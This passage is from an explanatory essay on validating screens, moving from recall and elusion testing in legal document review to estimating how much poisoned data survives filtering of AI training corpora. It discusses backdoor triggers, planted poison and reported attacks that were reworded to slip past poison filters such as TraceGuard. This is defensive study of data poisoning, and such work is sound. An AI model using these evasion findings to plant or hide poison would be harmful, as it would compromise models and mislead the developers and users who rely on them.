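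In *Gen AI TAR*, the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron is less comfortable with it. He calculates that if the ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed ten of 83 relevant documents, or 12%, so the study's reference answers were incomplete. If the changes were wrong, the AI's fluent reasoning had persuaded the expert to abandon correct decisions. No second expert checked the first, so the study can't show which happened. It also never tested whether the AI could persuade him to reject documents he had marked relevant. Cameron still accepts the main finding, and concludes that validation has to cover people and machine together.

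The study covered one collection, one review team and one set of AI instructions. Keeling acknowledges that it is not a universal benchmark and that results will vary with the data, the instructions and the people in charge.

### Keeping readers blind

Grossman and Cormack compare readers who know the earlier decisions to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. Hans could answer only when the questioner knew the answer, because he was picking up unintended cues. A reader who knows that a document came from the discards has a similar cue. Grossman and Cormack argue that this makes it impossible to bound the error in the estimate, however large the sample. The 95% upper bound accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't cover mistakes made because a reader expects to find nothing.

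Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, propose two ways to build blind readings into the review and illustrate them with the Irish case. Both aim to compare the review with what people would have found by reading everything, without letting the review's own decisions influence the comparison. They hold that recall estimates are valid only if the relevance judgements are independent of the process under test, and useful only for comparing methods, so in their view even a properly blind recall figure is poor evidence that a single search was adequate.

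### What judges have ordered

The model for sampling every pile is a 2018 order in a US antitrust case about broiler chickens, which Grossman helped to draw up as the court's special master, an expert appointed to manage such disputes. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, required each party to test its review with 3,000 documents:

- 500 that the review had identified as relevant
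- 500 that a human reader had marked irrelevant
- 2,000 that the classifier had excluded from human reading

The party then had to shuffle the documents together and give them to a lawyer who knew the case, without telling the lawyer where each came from or what anyone had decided about it. A party that used no classifier had to take 2,500 from the second pile instead, so manual review was not exempt. The other side would receive a table of all 3,000 decisions and a copy of each relevant document that the review had missed, unless it was legally privileged.

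Recall under this order is the estimated number of relevant documents in the first pile divided by the estimated number in all three. Judge Gilbert described recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review but refused to make any figure decisive. The content of the missed documents also mattered, since missing a few new and important ones could be worse than missing many near-duplicates.

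Even this design doesn't test the whole process. The order applies to the documents that remain after keyword searches and other culling, and assumes that those earlier steps were adequate. In Grossman and Cormack's three-stage example, this design would test the classifier and the readers but not the keywords.

Two later courts followed the same design. ACEDS reports that, in litigation against Uber over sexual assaults on passengers, the court rejected the company's plan to use only an elusion sample and required samples of the same sizes from the same three piles. In the insulin-pricing case, Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, wanted to leave out documents that had already been through quality control. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that Judge Singh feared this would make the recall figures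 opaque and possibly unreliable, and ordered the Broiler Chicken method.

Judge Singh otherwise left Express Scripts a lot of freedom. She declined to set a stopping point in advance, accepted the company's commitment to aim for at least 70% recall without making it binding, and thought it too early to make the company reveal which pile each sampled document came from. These orders settle particular disputes and don't ban elusion tests in general.

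### The case for the simpler test

An elusion test is easy to run and explain. The party draws one sample from one pile and counts the relevant documents in it, without needing to keep track of several piles or find an independent expert. The test saves less reading than it may seem to, though, because O'Halloran and colleagues give 2,395 documents as a typical elusion sample, and the Broiler Chicken design needs only about a quarter more.

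The realistic alternative to an imperfect test is often no test. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, where the parties had agreed to search by keyword, the judge observed that lawyers would sometimes rather not know what they had missed. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Hunton, reports that the court promoted elusion testing, which samples the discarded documents, as a remedy. A party that would otherwise check nothing learns a lot from even an imperfect sample.

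Defenders also appeal to a widely cited principle of the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, that the party handing over documents is best placed to choose how to search them. Judge Singh endorsed the principle and still found Express Scripts' plan unreasonable. Grossman and Cormack reply that the federal rules require a reasonable inquiry whatever method a party prefers, but they also say courts shouldn't impose the other side's method without strong evidence. The principle is weaker for training data, because a buyer who distrusts the curator's test can refuse the data.

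The best defence of the elusion test for a curator is that most of the criticism concerns recall. In Forrest's example, both calculations use the same estimate of 80,000 relevant documents in the unread pile. The shortcut went wrong because it used the readers' count uncorrected and left out the pile they had rejected. A curator who wants an upper bound on surviving items doesn't need the count of poison caught, and can cover wrongly rejected items by sampling everything the model will train on, including items that someone flagged and later cleared. Blind reading still matters because a reviewer who expects clean data may miss poison.

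### Adapting the design to poison

All the evidence above comes from legal documents, and the size of the errors may be different for poisoned training data. Errors may be smaller because an attacker either planted an item or didn't, whereas lawyers disagree partly about what relevance means. But they may be larger because attackers can design poisoned items to deceive reviewers, while nobody wrote the insurer's emails to deceive the barristers.

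Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second model checks the 20,000 flagged items in the running example and clears 15,000 as false alarms, 150 of them wrongly.

| Pile | Items | Poisoned | Used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and removed | 5,000 | 750 | No |
| Flagged and then cleared | 15,000 | 150 | Yes |
| Never flagged | 980,000 | 100 | Yes |

The filter flagged 90% of the poisoned items and the second model upheld 83% of those flags, so the whole screen has a recall of 75%. Now 250 poisoned items survive, and 150 of them (60%) are among the items that the filter flagged but the second model cleared, which make up only 1.5% of the training data. A curator who samples only items that the filter never flagged can't find those 150.

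The simplest correction is to draw all 300 reviews at random from the 995,000 items that remain. If all 300 are clean, the 95% upper bound is about 9,900 poisoned items, hardly higher than before. This bound covers the second model's mistakes as well as the filter's. But only four or five of the 300 will be cleared items, and the chance of finding any poison is about 7%.

The Broiler Chicken design suggests dividing the budget, for instance into 200 items that were never flagged, 80 that were cleared and 20 that were removed. This split has a 56% chance of finding at least one surviving poisoned item, nearly always among the 80. The curator would then know that the second model is returning poison to the corpus, a fault the curator can fix. The drawback is a weaker guarantee when reviewers find nothing. In the worst case, all the surviving poison is among the items that were never flagged,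 and 200 clean reviews there can only support a bound of about 14,600.

Spreading the reviews evenly is best if the curator needs the lowest bound on the poison left in the whole corpus. If the second model is new, or if an attacker could have learned what kinds of item it clears, it makes sense to use some reviews to check its decisions. This is more urgent when a filter learns from those decisions, since one mistaken clearance may teach it to pass similar poison in future.

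The 20 removed items add nothing to the bound. They are there to keep reviewers alert, because about three of them will be poisoned and reviewers can no longer assume that every item is clean. They also offer a rough check on whether reviewers recognise poison, although only the kinds that the screen already catches. (Correcting the bound for what reviewers miss takes a separate calculation.)

To keep the review blind, the curator has to remove every clue to an item's origin. Suspicion scores and the second model's explanations are obvious clues, but file names, formatting and item order can also reveal where an item came from. Someone other than the reviewers should draw and shuffle the sample.

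Reviewers may still benefit from seeing a model's reasons once they have recorded a blind decision. Cameron's complaint that Redgrave rechecked in only one direction is fair when the goal is to measure recall. For an upper bound on surviving poison, however, it is safer to recheck only the items reviewers called clean, because this can only raise the count of poisoned items, and the bound with it. Rechecking only the items they called poisoned could lower the bound without good reason, especially if the curator is hoping for a clean result.

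## Using extra information to stretch a small review budget

Random sampling uses almost nothing the curator knows about the data. The screen has usually given every item a suspicion score, but only about three of 300 random reviews would fall in the most suspicious 1% of the passed pool. The curator may also have a language model that can label all 980,000 items, examples of known attacks, a second screen, or records of earlier corpora. In the running example, where 100 poisoned items survive, 300 random reviews have only a 3% chance of finding any of them.

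Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved a minimum number of reviews that applies however the curator chooses items. Getting a much smaller bound from 300 reviews therefore requires an assumption about the attacker, the screen or the history of the data. How useful a method is depends on how believable its assumption is.

### Reading suspicious items more often

In stratified sampling, the curator divides the pool into groups and samples some more heavily than others. Importance sampling goes further and gives each item its own chance of selection, usually a higher one for a more suspicious item. Either way, reviewers see a distorted picture of the pool, so the curator has to weight what they find. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

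estimated surviving items = sum of 1/πᵢ over the poisoned items found

Here πᵢ is item i's chance of entering the sample. Suppose the curator reviews 200 items from the most suspicious 1% of the passed pool (9,800 items) and 100 from the other 970,200. Each item in the suspicious group has a 1 in 49 chance of selection, so a poisoned item found there counts as 49 poisoned items. One found in the rest of the pool counts as 9,702.

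However poor the scores are, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true number, as long as the curator knows each item's chance of selection and none is zero. Well-chosen groups can also make the estimate vary much less from sample to sample. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) includes a test on a classifier with a known recall of 95%. Drawing 60 items from each of ten groups and weighting them cut the spread of the recall estimates over 1,000 trials from 0.034 to 0.014.

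The main benefit for a curator is a better chance of finding poison. The table shows that chance for the 200/100 split if 100 poisoned items survive screening.

| Surviving items in the most suspicious 1% | Chance that the split review finds poison | Chance with 300 random reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 0 | 1% | 3% |

This is a large improvement if the scores are good. If they are useless, about one surviving item will be in the top 1% by chance, and the curator loses nothing. The curator does worse only if the attacker has made the poison look less suspicious than ordinary data.

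The guaranteed bound, however, gets much worse, because only 100 reviews now cover 99% of the pool. If all 300 reviewed items are clean and the curator splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two groups, the suspicious group holds at most about 180 poisoned items and the rest at most about 35,100. The total is about 35,300, compared with about 9,700 under random sampling. Splitting the risk accounts for some of the increase, but treating all 300 reviews as a single test still gives about 28,600.

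If a curator assumes that at least half of the surviving poison is in the top 1%, the same 300 clean reviews support a much tighter bound of about 290. The whole improvement comes from that assumption, which the sample can't confirm because reviewers found no poison.

An unbiased estimate can also be too low most of the time. Suppose 50 of the surviving items are in the suspicious group and 50 are in the rest. More than 99 times in 100, reviewers will find none of the 50 in the rest, and their estimates in those cases will average about 50, half the true total. Occasionally they will find one, which adds 9,702 to the estimate. These rare, large overestimates raise the long-run average to the correct value of 100.

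The usual margin of error can be far too small when reviewers miss poisoned items outside the suspicious group. If they find one poisoned item in the suspicious group and none in the rest, the estimate is 49 poisoned items, and a standard 95% interval has an upper limit of about 144. But if the rest contained 5,000 poisoned items, reviewers would still find none of them 60% of the time.

### How far to trust the scores

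Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, combine weighted sampling with a classifier that learns during the review. In each round, the classifier ranks all N documents, and the program draws a batch at random, giving the document at rank r a chance proportional to log(N/r). Reviewers read the batch, the classifier retrains on their decisions, and the next batch is a tenth larger. A document's overall chance of selection combines all the rounds:

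πᵢ = 1 − (1 − pᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − pᵢ₂)^n₂ × ...

where pᵢₜ is its chance on each draw in round t and nₜ is the number of draws in that round. Reviewers stop when the relevant documents they have found, divided by the recall they want, reach the estimated total. A more cautious version adds one standard error to the estimate first.

Li and Kanoulas prove that their estimates are unbiased, but acknowledge that they have no such proof for their estimates of the uncertainty. They tested the method on medical abstracts and two large collections of emails. In those collections, an average of 0.1% to 2.2% of documents were relevant to each topic.

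The passed pool is a harder case because the classifier learns from what reviewers find. After 300 clean reviews, it has no new examples of poison and has learned little about which items to check next. The logarithmic rule also rarely selects low-ranked items. In the passed pool, it would draw about 17 of 300 items from the most suspicious 1%, but only one or two from the least suspicious tenth. An attacker who got all 100 surviving items into that tenth would cut the chance of detection from 3% to about 0.2%.

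*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. The company samples content in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score, and weights the results. In production, these samples were 6 to 11 times richer in violations than samples drawn by views alone. However, relying heavily on scores can make estimates worse, even when the sample is large.

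In a simulation with 10,000 labels and violations in 0.5% of the content, using the risk score narrowed the interval by 46%, and squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the plain score did, because an item with a low score then carries a very large weight if it is a violation. Pinterest typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, mostly by machine, so it has violations to count, but a curator with 300 reviews usually won't have any.

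*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on rare cases. It compares several ways of choosing which items to label, including three that favour items that are hard for a model to classify. One of its eight datasets contained 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223, or about 0.15%, were fraudulent. With a budget of 2.5% of the transactions, or roughly 3,560 labels, those three methods produced 95% intervals that contained the true number only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling.

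Wu and colleagues suspect that the model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the score-guided methods seldom selected them. A sample without any of those 39 tends to produce too low an estimate and too narrow an interval. All the methods achieved close to 95% coverage on the other seven datasets, so score-guided sampling isn't unsound in general. But in the running example, the surviving poison is 15 times rarer than the fraud, the budget is less than a tenth as large, and a poisoner would be trying to cause this kind of confident mistake.

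Financial auditors face an easier version of this problem. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) uses machine predictions to help estimate how much of a company's reported money is misstated. Good predictions improve the method a lot, and the influence of uninformative ones is phased out as the audit proceeds. Auditors also know the size of each transaction, so they can favour large ones without having to guess which are fraudulent. Data curators can't prioritise items by size in this way, because every poisoned item adds the same amount to the total.

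A sensible compromise is to keep part of the budget fully random. Suppose the curator draws 150 items from the whole passed pool and another 150 from the most suspicious 1%. If all of them are clean, the upper bound on surviving poisoned items is about 19,400, wherever those items are in the pool. This is twice the bound from 300 random reviews, but the chance of finding poison rises from 3% to about 55% if half of the 100 surviving poisoned items are in the most suspicious 1%.

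### Machine labels on everything

Instead of using a model to choose what people read, a curator could have it label the whole pool and then use the human reviews to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. To estimate the share of items that are poisoned, the curator calculates

average machine label in the pool − average of (machine label − human label) in the sample

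with 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean. The second term corrects for the model's errors. If people read a random sample and the model didn't learn from their labels, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name of the difference estimator.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the reviewers disagree. Suppose the model marks 50 of the 980,000 items as poisoned, of which 40 really are, and misses the other 60 poisoned items. It is then wrong about 70 items. The variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to that number, whereas with human labels alone it is roughly proportional to the number of poisoned items, which is 100. Using the model therefore cuts the variance by about 30%.

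A slightly worse model that wrongly marked 0.1% of clean items would make about 980 false alarms, and the variance would be about ten times higher than with no model. Dobi and colleagues make a similar point about Pinterest's machine labels. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong.

With 300 reviews, even the better model's estimate will usually go uncorrected, because about 97% of random samples will include none of the 50 items it marked and none of the 60 it missed. Both the reviewers and the model then label all 300 items clean, so the correction and its estimated error are both zero. The curator would report exactly 50 surviving items when the true number is 100. A nominal 95% interval would therefore miss the true number about 97% of the time. Webber found the same failure in normal approximations to recall.

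Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide versions that don't rely on a large sample. These versions have to allow for errors that 300 reviews could easily have missed, which brings the bound back into the thousands.

A later refinement, PPI++, uses the human sample to decide how much weight to give the machine labels. The paper introducing it says that it always improves on intervals from human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds only for large samples. With few human labels, the method can misestimate the model's quality, and that error may outweigh the benefit of using the machine labels. If the labels follow a normal distribution, PPI++ helps only when the correlation between machine and human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. For 300 human labels, this threshold is about 0.06, which is low.

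Poison labels are far from normally distributed, though. PPI++ weights the machine labels according to their covariance with the human labels. If reviewers find no poison, every human label is zero, so the covariance is zero and the machine labels get no weight. The estimate is then zero surviving items with an estimated error of zero, the same result the curator would get without a model. Mani and colleagues found overconfidence even in a much easier case. On protein structure data, with 20 human labels and a correlation of 0.81, the simplest version's 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time.

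Machine labels can still be very useful for choosing which items people review. If a curator's model marks 50 items, people can read all 50, and in this example they would find 40 poisoned items to remove.

### Planting known poison

A curator can also test the screen directly by adding known poisoned items to the corpus before screening and counting how many it catches. The curator knows which items are planted, so measuring recall on them takes no human reviews. All 300 reviews are then free for the flagged pool, where poison is much more common. (The curator must keep a list of the planted items and remove any that pass.)

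Suppose the curator plants 1,000 items and the screen catches 900. Reviewers then read 300 of the other flagged items and find 14 poisoned. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each measurement, the screen misses at most about 12% of poison like the planted kind, and the flagged pool holds at most about 1,540 real poisoned items. If the screen catches real poison at the same rate as planted poison, then

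surviving items ≤ 1,540 × 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 210

This leaves out chance variation in which real items get through, but the gain is still very large. Random review of the passed pool could only support a bound of about 9,700, and the true number in the running example is 100.

The curator gets this improvement by assuming that the real attack resembles the planted one. If another attacker had added 5,000 items of a kind the screen never catches, the calculation would not change.

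Published tests show how much a filter's recall can vary between attacks. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of the same name on 19 attacks against models trained on image-text pairs, each in effect a planted-poison test. It also tested several other filters on the same data, including CLIPScore, which checks how well each image matches its text, and VDC, which uses pretrained models to look for inconsistencies between the two. The table gives the percentage of poisoned items that three of the filters caught in five of the attacks.

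| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Targeted Poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 100% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 90.0% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A curator who used VDC and planted only MM-Poison would conclude that VDC caught 99% of poison, but it caught none of the poison from MP-Nav. Planting several kinds of attack helps, but only with attacks the curator has thought of.

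TraceGuard did far better on average. It looks for patterns that an attack may need in order to work, such as a phrase that recurs across otherwise unrelated images. Across the 19 attacks, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and removed an average of 5.4% of the clean data. Its recall never fell below 90%, and was the highest or joint-highest on 17 of the attacks.

Even so, a curator couldn't safely apply the 98.4% figure to the running example. In a test that varied the amount of poison, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates tested below 5%, and only 0.1% of the curator's corpus is poisoned. Li and colleagues also tried attackers who knew how the filter worked. Giving Text-Guided Backdoor two alternative wordings cut recall from 100% to about 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from under 2% to 16%. Another adapted attack cut recall to 1%, but the adaptation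 made the attack much weaker. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) had already shown that attackers who design poison around common filters can get past them.

TraceGuard also removed a lot of data from corpora that contained no poison. It discarded 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source corpora and 20% of those in a corpus that mixed sources. In a corpus of a million examples, that would be 50,000 to 200,000 good ones. A curator therefore can't infer the amount of poison from the size of the flagged pool, and needs people to check a sample of the pool before doing the calculation above.

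### Comparing two screens

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. A curator with two screens can do something similar, by a method known as capture–recapture. If screen A catches a poisoned items, screen B catches b, and c of those are the same items, then

estimated total = a × b / c

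Suppose screen A caught 60 poisoned items and screen B caught 50, including 30 that A also caught. B therefore caught half of the poisoned items that A caught. If the screens work independently, B should also have caught about half of all the poisoned items, so there were about 100 in total. Together the screens caught 80, so about 20 survived. People need to confirm which flagged items are poisoned, but they don't have to read any of the items that passed both screens.

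Two screens for poisoned data are unlikely to be independent. Developers may train both on the same known attacks or build them on the same language model, and some poison is harder to recognise than the rest. If the screens tend to catch the same items, their overlap is larger than it would be if they were independent, and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 poisoned items and the screens catch 60 and 50 as before, but now have 45 in common. The formula gives a total of 67. Since the screens caught 65 different items between them, the curator would conclude that about two survive, when the true number is 35.

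Items that neither screen can catch are an even worse problem because they don't affect the counts. If the corpus in the original example also held 100 subtler items that both screens always missed, the counts would still be 60, 50 and 30. The estimate would still be 20 surviving items, but the true number would be 120.

With more screens, the curator can relax the assumption that every poisoned item is equally easy to catch. The statistician Anne Chao developed an estimator in the 1980s that uses only the number of items caught exactly once, f₁, and exactly twice, f₂:

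estimated missed items = f₁² / (2f₂)

If many screens catch 40 items once and 20 items twice, Chao's formula estimates that 40 items were missed. It relies on the items caught only once because they are the most like those never caught. With only a few screens, the formula needs a small correction. When some items are harder to catch than others, it estimates a lower limit on the number missed. That is useful to an ecologist who wants to show that a forest has at least a certain number of species. A curator needs an upper limit to approve a corpus, so Chao's estimate can be grounds for concern but not for approval.

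A random sample of the whole corpus, used as the second catch, is certain to be independent of the first, because nothing about an item affects whether a random draw picks it. But 300 random items would include at least one of the corpus's 1,000 poisoned items only about one time in four, so the two catches would rarely overlap.

### Starting from a prior belief

The remaining approach is to use what the curator believed before the review. Bayesian statistics represents this belief as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the review data. The result is a direct statement of probability, such as a 95% chance that no more than some number of poisoned items survive. This is often what people want to know, and many misread the ordinary 95% upper bound this way.

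A convenient family of priors for elusion is the beta distribution with parameters 1 and b, which has an average of 1/(1 + b). After n clean reviews, the second parameter becomes b + n, and the 95% limit on elusion is

1 − 0.05^(1/(b + n))

This is the formula for a clean random sample with b added to the number of reviews, so the prior has the same effect as b earlier clean reviews.

| Prior belief about the number of surviving items | 95% limit before the review | 95% limit after 300 clean reviews |
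|---|---|---|
| Every level of elusion equally likely (b = 1) | 931,000 | 9,700 |
| About 980 on average (b = 999) | 2,930 | 2,260 |
| About 98 on average (b = 9,999) | 294 | 285 |

With the first prior, nearly all the information comes from the reviews, so the limit is almost the same as the ordinary bound. With the third, the curator reports a limit of 285, which looks far better than 9,700, but would have reported 294 without reading anything. The limit can change substantially even between two priors that statisticians regard as uninformative. Jeffreys' prior, which puts more weight on very low and very high levels of elusion, gives a limit of about 6,250 after the same 300 reviews.

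A strong prior can be reasonable if evidence supports it, such as a careful audit by the curator that found ten thousand similar items from the same supplier to be clean. But that audit is relevant only if the current corpus was produced in the same way, and it would be misleading if an attacker started last month. A buyer with a different prior also has no reason to accept the seller's result.

The beta priors describe how much poison there might be, but a curator may be more worried about whether anyone attacked the corpus at all. Suppose the curator thinks there is a 50% chance that no poison survives and a 50% chance that 250 poisoned items do, the number Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor. Even if the 250 items survive, a random review of 300 items will find none of them about 93% of the time. After a clean review, the probability that they are there falls from 50% to 48%.

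## Relying on spot checks and rules of thumb

If finding no poison in 300 random examples barely changes a curator's belief about whether anyone attacked the corpus, the curator may do better to look wherever something seems wrong. These spot checks take little effort, and a person following a suspicion can find patterns that a small random sample would almost certainly miss.

### What following a suspicion can find

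Suppose all 100 surviving items in the running example contain the same odd phrase, because the attacker needed a trigger. A random sample of 300 would nearly always miss them all. But a curator who listed the phrases that recur across unrelated requests might notice this one in an afternoon, read three examples, and remove all 100 with a single search. Counting phrases uses none of the 300 reviews. The curator can also adjust the effort, looking harder when something turns up.

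In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) show how far a lead can go in a legal search. They were looking for documents that a team of lawyers had missed. A key phrase in the case was "trap correction", but some documents called the same thing "wire warp" and others called it the "shunt correction system". The inventor's own papers used the name "Roman circle method", which led to tests in another city, where people had written about the "air truck". Blair and Maron followed this trail for more than 40 hours. They stopped because they ran out of time, and saw no reason to think they had reached the end.

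Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, compared this way of working with fixed selection rules, using an AI agent in place of a person. They used a real training corpus of 26.5 million Slovak web documents that had already passed automatic filters. The agent could run counts over the whole corpus without using up its reading limit, and then choose up to 300 documents to read. The same model also read 300 documents selected by a fixed rule, such as a random draw or the documents whose language the filters were least sure of.

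In three runs, the agent found a machine-generated content farm of 1.4 million documents, several networks of adult spam, and Czech text labelled as Slovak. The smallest of these groups made up 0.12% of the corpus, so a random sample of 300 documents would contain none of it about 70% of the time.

However, the fixed rules did just as well. The model that read the random sample also found the content farm, which made up 5% of the corpus. Reading the documents with the least certain language produced more confirmed findings than any of the agent's runs, at under half the cost. One of the agent's seven findings was probably a mistake, because a native speaker who labelled 14 of its documents without knowing their origin found only one defective. The agent's advantage was that it turned each finding into a simple rule, so a computer could run all seven rules over the whole corpus in under a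 second and count every match.

All of this was ordinary junk that nobody had tried to hide from an auditor. Even the smallest group was more than ten times as common as the surviving poison in the running example.

### Why recall figures deserve less trust

The case for spot checks is also stronger if formal estimates are less reliable than they seem. Grossman and Cormack have argued for years that lawyers trust recall estimates too much, partly because recall depends on who judges relevance. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2018), they explain that if two competent reviewers each mark 100 documents in a collection as relevant, they will probably have only about 67 in common. A search that finds 65% of what an independent reviewer would mark may therefore be about as good as a person reading everything, and the 65% doesn't mean that the search missed 35% of the relevant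 documents.

Grossman and Cormack also think lawyers use recall for the wrong purpose. Researchers developed it to compare search methods on the same task, much as five-year survival rates help doctors compare cancer treatments. A doctor can't measure a five-year survival rate in one patient at the time of treatment. They argue that in a single lawsuit, a recall estimate from a few hundred or even 2,400 documents "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

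In *Global Aerospace*, the case with the 75% recall target, the party handing over documents reported 81% recall, but this covered only the documents that the classifier selected for reading. An independent assessment suggested that the human readers then recognised about 70% of the relevant ones, which would bring recall for the whole process down to about 57%. Grossman and Cormack object to treating a poorly specified number as a pass mark, though they don't claim that the search was inadequate. Such a pass mark also gives a party reason to prefer whichever measurement produces the higher figure.

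Grossman and Cormack recommend starting with a method that experiments have already shown to be reliable, and using it as the experimenters did. A method can have high average recall and still be unreliable. One that finds everything four times in five and nothing the fifth time averages 80%, but few people would accept a one-in-five chance of complete failure. During the review itself, lawyers can rely on simpler signs of progress instead of formal tests. Grossman and Cormack have an interest in this argument because they developed one of the methods they recommend, although their method also did well in public trials against rival teams.

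This is a weaker defence of spot checks than it may appear. Grossman and Cormack want methods tested more before use, and they argue that the difficulty of estimating recall doesn't excuse anyone from checking the result. Testing in advance is also less reassuring for a curator than for a lawyer, because poisoners can adapt to a screen that did well in tests, as the reworded attacks on TraceGuard showed.

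### Rules for ending a review

Grossman and Cormack developed continuous active learning, a form of technology-assisted review in which reviewers always read the documents that the classifier currently ranks highest. Relevant documents are usually common at first and then become scarce, and several rules of thumb for when to stop reviewing are based on this decline.

The simplest rule of thumb is to stop when a batch contains too few relevant documents. If one document in ten is relevant, reviewers must read about ten to find one, and at some point finding another isn't worth the effort. A common version stops when a batch of 200 contains 20 or fewer relevant documents. The barristers in the Irish insurance case used a version that waits longer before stopping.

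The knee rule looks at the whole curve of finds. Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, plot the number of relevant documents found against the number read, locate the sharpest bend (the "knee"), and compare the rate of finds on either side:

slope ratio = (finds before the knee / documents read before it) ÷ ((finds after the knee + 1) / documents read after it)

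Suppose reviewers find 170 relevant documents in the first 500 they read and 10 in the next 1,500. The rate falls from 0.34 to about 0.007, and the slope ratio is about 46. Once reviewers have found 150 relevant documents, they can stop if the ratio is at least 6. If they have found fewer, the required ratio rises by one for each relevant document short of 150. They must always read at least 1,000 documents.

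Other rules set a budget. Reviewers can stop after a fixed number of batches, which makes the amount of work predictable but ignores what they find. The "2399" rule allows 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for each relevant one found. Cormack and Grossman's budget rule ends the review when the slope ratio is at least 6 and reviewers have read at least ten times the size of the collection divided by the number of relevant documents found. It also ends the review once they have read three-quarters of the collection, even if those conditions aren't met.

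Cormack and Grossman tested their rules on 555 search tasks from eight test collections, with a goal of 70% recall. The knee rule reached the goal in about 99% of tasks overall, and in 93% to 100% depending on the collection. The budget rule reached it in 97% to 100%. Both rules required a lot of reading. The average number of documents reviewed before stopping ranged from 3,900 to 173,000 across collections for the knee rule, and from 19,000 to 191,000 for the budget rule.

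*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) compares more rules over 450 simulated reviews of news articles. It measures how far each rule ended up from the goal in either direction, because a rule that never stopped would always reach the goal. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for a goal of 70% recall. It also compares the amount of reading under each rule, including any further reading needed after stopping too soon, with the least that would have reached the goal.

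| Rule | Typical distance from 70% recall | Reading compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Knee | 18 points | 2.4 times |
| Budget | 18 points | 4.0 times |
| "2399" | 26 points | 3.8 times |
| Stop at the first low-yield batch | 50 points | 13.7 times |
| Wait three more rounds after a low-yield batch | 35 points | 5.2 times |

Stopping at the first low-yield batch is clearly unsafe. The typical error was 50 points against a recall goal of 70%. Since a review can overshoot that goal by at most 30 points, at least about 40% of these reviews must have fallen short. Waiting for three more rounds helped, but average recall was still only 67%. Yang and colleagues did not test stopping after a fixed number of batches.

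None of these rules works for a curator with 300 reviews and very little poison to find. Suppose reviewers read the passed pool from most to least suspicious and find nothing. They would stop after the first batch under the low-yield rule, after 2,399 items under the "2399" rule, and after 735,000 items, or three-quarters of the pool, under the budget rule. Under the knee rule they would never stop, because the slope ratio stays at zero when they find nothing.

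The rules disagree so widely because their designers assumed there would be something to find. Every task in Cormack and Grossman's tests had at least four relevant documents, and Yang and colleagues started each review from a document they knew to be relevant. When reviewers find no poison, the low yield could mean that none is left or that the classifier can't recognise it.

### How corpus builders check their data

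People who build large training corpora can read only a tiny share of the documents. In *Olmo 3* (2025), automatic filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. Reviewing 300 of the remaining documents would cover one in 129 million.

The most systematic human reading comes from HPLT, a project that builds web corpora in many languages. For *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), researchers read 200 random documents in each of 22 languages, 50 from each of four groups of web crawls. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 random documents each, averaging 348, and the researchers calculated exact 95% intervals for each kind of problem. They reported, for example, that pornography made up less than 2% of the documents in most languages.

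The readers were looking for pornography, formatting debris, unnatural text and the wrong language, and did not check for poison. If they had also looked for poison and found none in 348 documents, they could have stated an upper bound of about 0.9% on the share of poisoned documents in that language. That bound would be far too high to rule out a backdoor, but they could have found it without reading any more documents. Their judgments also varied widely. One Czech reader called 34% of the text unnatural, and another only 1%.

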